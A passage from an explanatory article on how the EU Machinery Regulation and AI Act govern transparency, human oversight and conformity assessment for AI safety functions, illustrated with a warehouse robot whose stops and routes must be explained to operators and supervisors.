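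The recitals, which explain the lawmakers' reasons, don't settle whether a network frozen after training needs third-party assessment. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense, so it fits the first half of the exemption better than the second. In recital 54, the lawmakers justify third-party assessment by the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of self-evolving systems, and freezing a network doesn't make it less opaque. Intertek (2025) takes the broad view that reinforcement learning is covered even if the policy is frozen after training, but the company sells certification and so gains from a broad reading.

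Another argument for the broad reading applies to safety functions. A safety function that keeps modifying itself in use would find it very hard to comply with the ban on hazardous changes. If only such systems counted as self-evolving, the two categories for learned safety systems would cover very few products that anyone could lawfully sell. The wording alone slightly favours the narrow reading, but the purpose of the rules favours the broad one, and a cautious manufacturer would plan for it.

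No official guidance settles the question yet. The Commission's guide to the regulation, which the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group is drafting, won't bind courts even when it is finished. The group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) reports a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. By 11 November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished.

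Industry associations had asked that outside assessment of AI not start until at least 24 months after the guide covered the topic. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay, and the associations appear to have dropped the request in early 2026. The assessment duty will probably start before anyone has officially explained whom it covers.

### The AI Act applies only indirectly

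The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to requiring what a robot's supervisor needs. Article 13 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI safety components. It requires such a system to be transparent enough for its *deployer*, the organisation using it, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output.

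Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the Act's term for over-reliance. These requirements relate much more closely to whether people intervene correctly than the Machinery Regulation's provisions on stress and fatigue do.

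Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act no longer apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act's product list where only a few provisions apply, including the rule that decides what is high-risk. The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14. The version of the Machinery Regulation consolidated on 29 May 2026 predates this change, and its only amendment deals with emergency procedures.

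| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory, including the duty to explain |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties start for uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | They start for AI in other regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by then |

(The Parliament's summary gives 14 January 2027 for the Machinery Regulation, which the EU later corrected. Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) has the right date.)

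For up to eighteen months, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the new requirements on transparency and oversight. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system. These duties may never apply to machinery, because Article 26 isn't among the provisions that the Commission must reflect. The omission makes some sense, because Annex III governs the design of machines and not the conduct of employers, and member states can still make their own rules to protect people who use machines. But good training matters as much as a good display, and the omnibus leaves training to other laws.

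*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, notes that the change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change "so concerning" because AI is taking over work that mechanical safeguards used to do.

### A warehouse robot under these rules

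Suppose a warehouse robot chooses its routes with a policy that its manufacturer trained by reinforcement learning and then froze. A camera with a neural network detects people, and a hand-written safety filter stops the robot whenever anyone is within 2 m. The robot has to communicate different things depending on who is asking.

| Person | Role in the regulation | What they must receive |
|---|---|---|
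| Worker who gives the robot its jobs | Operator | Planned actions and reasons, if the robot counts as self-evolving |
| Technician who cleans or repairs it | Operator | The same |
| Person watching the fleet from an office | Supervisor | A complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and position, and alerts when they must intervene |
| Worker picking goods in the same aisle | Exposed person, when in the danger zone | An appropriate response and any necessary warnings, but no reasons |

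The worker in the aisle is the person most likely to wonder why the robot has stopped, but has no legal right to an explanation. The simplest remedy is to show the operator's message on the robot, where everyone can read it.

The supervisor may only stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position, and the robot must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off. The regulation doesn't expressly entitle supervisors to reasons either, although someone who starts and stops a robot could arguably count as an operator. The alerts supervisors receive must at least distinguish stops that need intervention from those that don't, so a single "waiting" state like the switching robot's would probably not comply.

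A safety stop does not fit the phrase "planned actions" well, because the policy planned to keep driving. If the robot announces that plan and the filter then stops the robot, the announcement is wrong. The message should therefore describe the action after filtering and what will happen next, for example "Stopped: person within 2 m. Continues to bay 12 when the aisle is clear." If the camera has failed, the message should name the fault and whom to call. "Constraint active" would be true in both cases but would not help the operator decide whether to wait or call a technician.

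Detours are harder to explain, because the policy stores no reason for its route. The robot can still announce its destination and its next turn. A language model could supply a reason, but it might be false even if the operator understands it. The regulation uses the word "accurate" for the supervisor's view but not for the operator's explanation. A requirement to communicate why a machine acts presumably means giving the real reason, but it would be better to state this explicitly.

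The filter is ordinary software and falls under recital 55's exemption. The network that detects people may not. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a very similar example of a safety component under the AI Act: computer vision that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop or slowdown. If a frozen network counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it. Otherwise, it could still be on the more lenient list as a device that detects people. The draft guidelines treat products on either list as high-risk, so the requirements due by 2028 would probably apply to the detector either way. The draft dates from May 2026, before the omnibus became law, and the final version may differ.

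### No standard for testing comprehension

No harmonised standard yet sets out how to test whether a robot's explanation is comprehensible. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a note from a French occupational-safety body, reported in July 2026 that there were no harmonised standards on AI under the regulation, and none appears to have been published since. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), reviewers were checking about 670 older standards against the new law, and participants worried that the older standards only partly covered its AI requirements.

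Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. Those standards are also late, which is one reason the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Meeting them would give a presumption of conformity only with the requirements on high-risk AI, so a robot that met them could still fail the ergonomics duty to explain itself.

A manufacturer who wants evidence in the meantime has to design a test. For the warehouse robot, operators could watch a series of stops, some caused by a person, some by a camera fault and some by a blocked route. After each message, they would say what the robot will do next and whether they need to act. The series should also include runs in which the camera misses a person and the robot reports that it is continuing to bay 12, to test whether operators press stop. The law sets no pass mark, so the manufacturer, or the notified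 body if there is one, would have to decide how many missed stops to allow.
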